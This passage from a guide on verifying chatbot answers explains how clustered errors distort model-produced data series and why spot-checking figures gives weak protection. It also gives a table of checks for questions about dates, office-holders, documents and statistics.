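Real errors are unlikely to be independent. For example, a model that confuses two price series may get a whole decade wrong. Such clustering raises the chance of a perfect table above 8%, and to 95% if the figures are either all right or all wrong. But clustered errors can do more damage, because a decade of wrong prices can create a false trend. Models also tend to be less accurate about earlier decades, so a change over time in a table may partly reflect a change in the model's accuracy.

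Even an isolated wrong price in the middle of a series distorts two annual changes, the one from the previous year and the one to the next year.

Checking a few figures gives little protection against errors. If 3 of the 50 are wrong, a user who checks 5 at random will miss all three about 72% of the time, and one who checks 10 will miss them about half the time. For a 95% chance of finding at least one error, the user would have to check 31. Downloading the official series is usually quicker, and the model can still help to find the right series, convert units or write a program to plot it.

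### Checks for each kind of question

The best way to check a model's answer depends on what the user wants to know. The model's own stated confidence is a poor substitute for a check, because some models overstate what they can recall and others understate it. Agreement from another chatbot is better evidence, but both may have learned the same mistake.

| Question | Check |
|---|---|
| A value in a given year | Find the figure in the issuing agency's or company's own publication. Note the unit and whether it is a first print or a revised value. |
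| Who held a post in a given year | Use a list with start and end dates. If the post changed hands that year, specify the day. |
| The date of an event | Find a document from the time, such as a newspaper or official record, and check whether it gives the date of the event or only of the report. |
| What people knew in a given year | Read textbooks, guidelines or journals published by then. Use later histories to find these sources, and watch for hindsight. |
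| How someone at the time would have put it | Compare the answer with several documents by similar people. Look up suspicious phrases in a dated text collection, and never quote the answer as a source. |
| Whether a document exists | Search the holding institution's catalogue for the reference number and check that the description matches. If nothing turns up, ask an archivist and mention that the reference came from a chatbot. |
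| Whether a document mentions something | Search the document or a reliable edition of it. Don't rely on a chatbot's "yes" or "no". |
| What a supplied document says | Compare quotations, names and dates with the page image. |
| A series of figures | Download the complete series from its publisher and use the same version throughout. |
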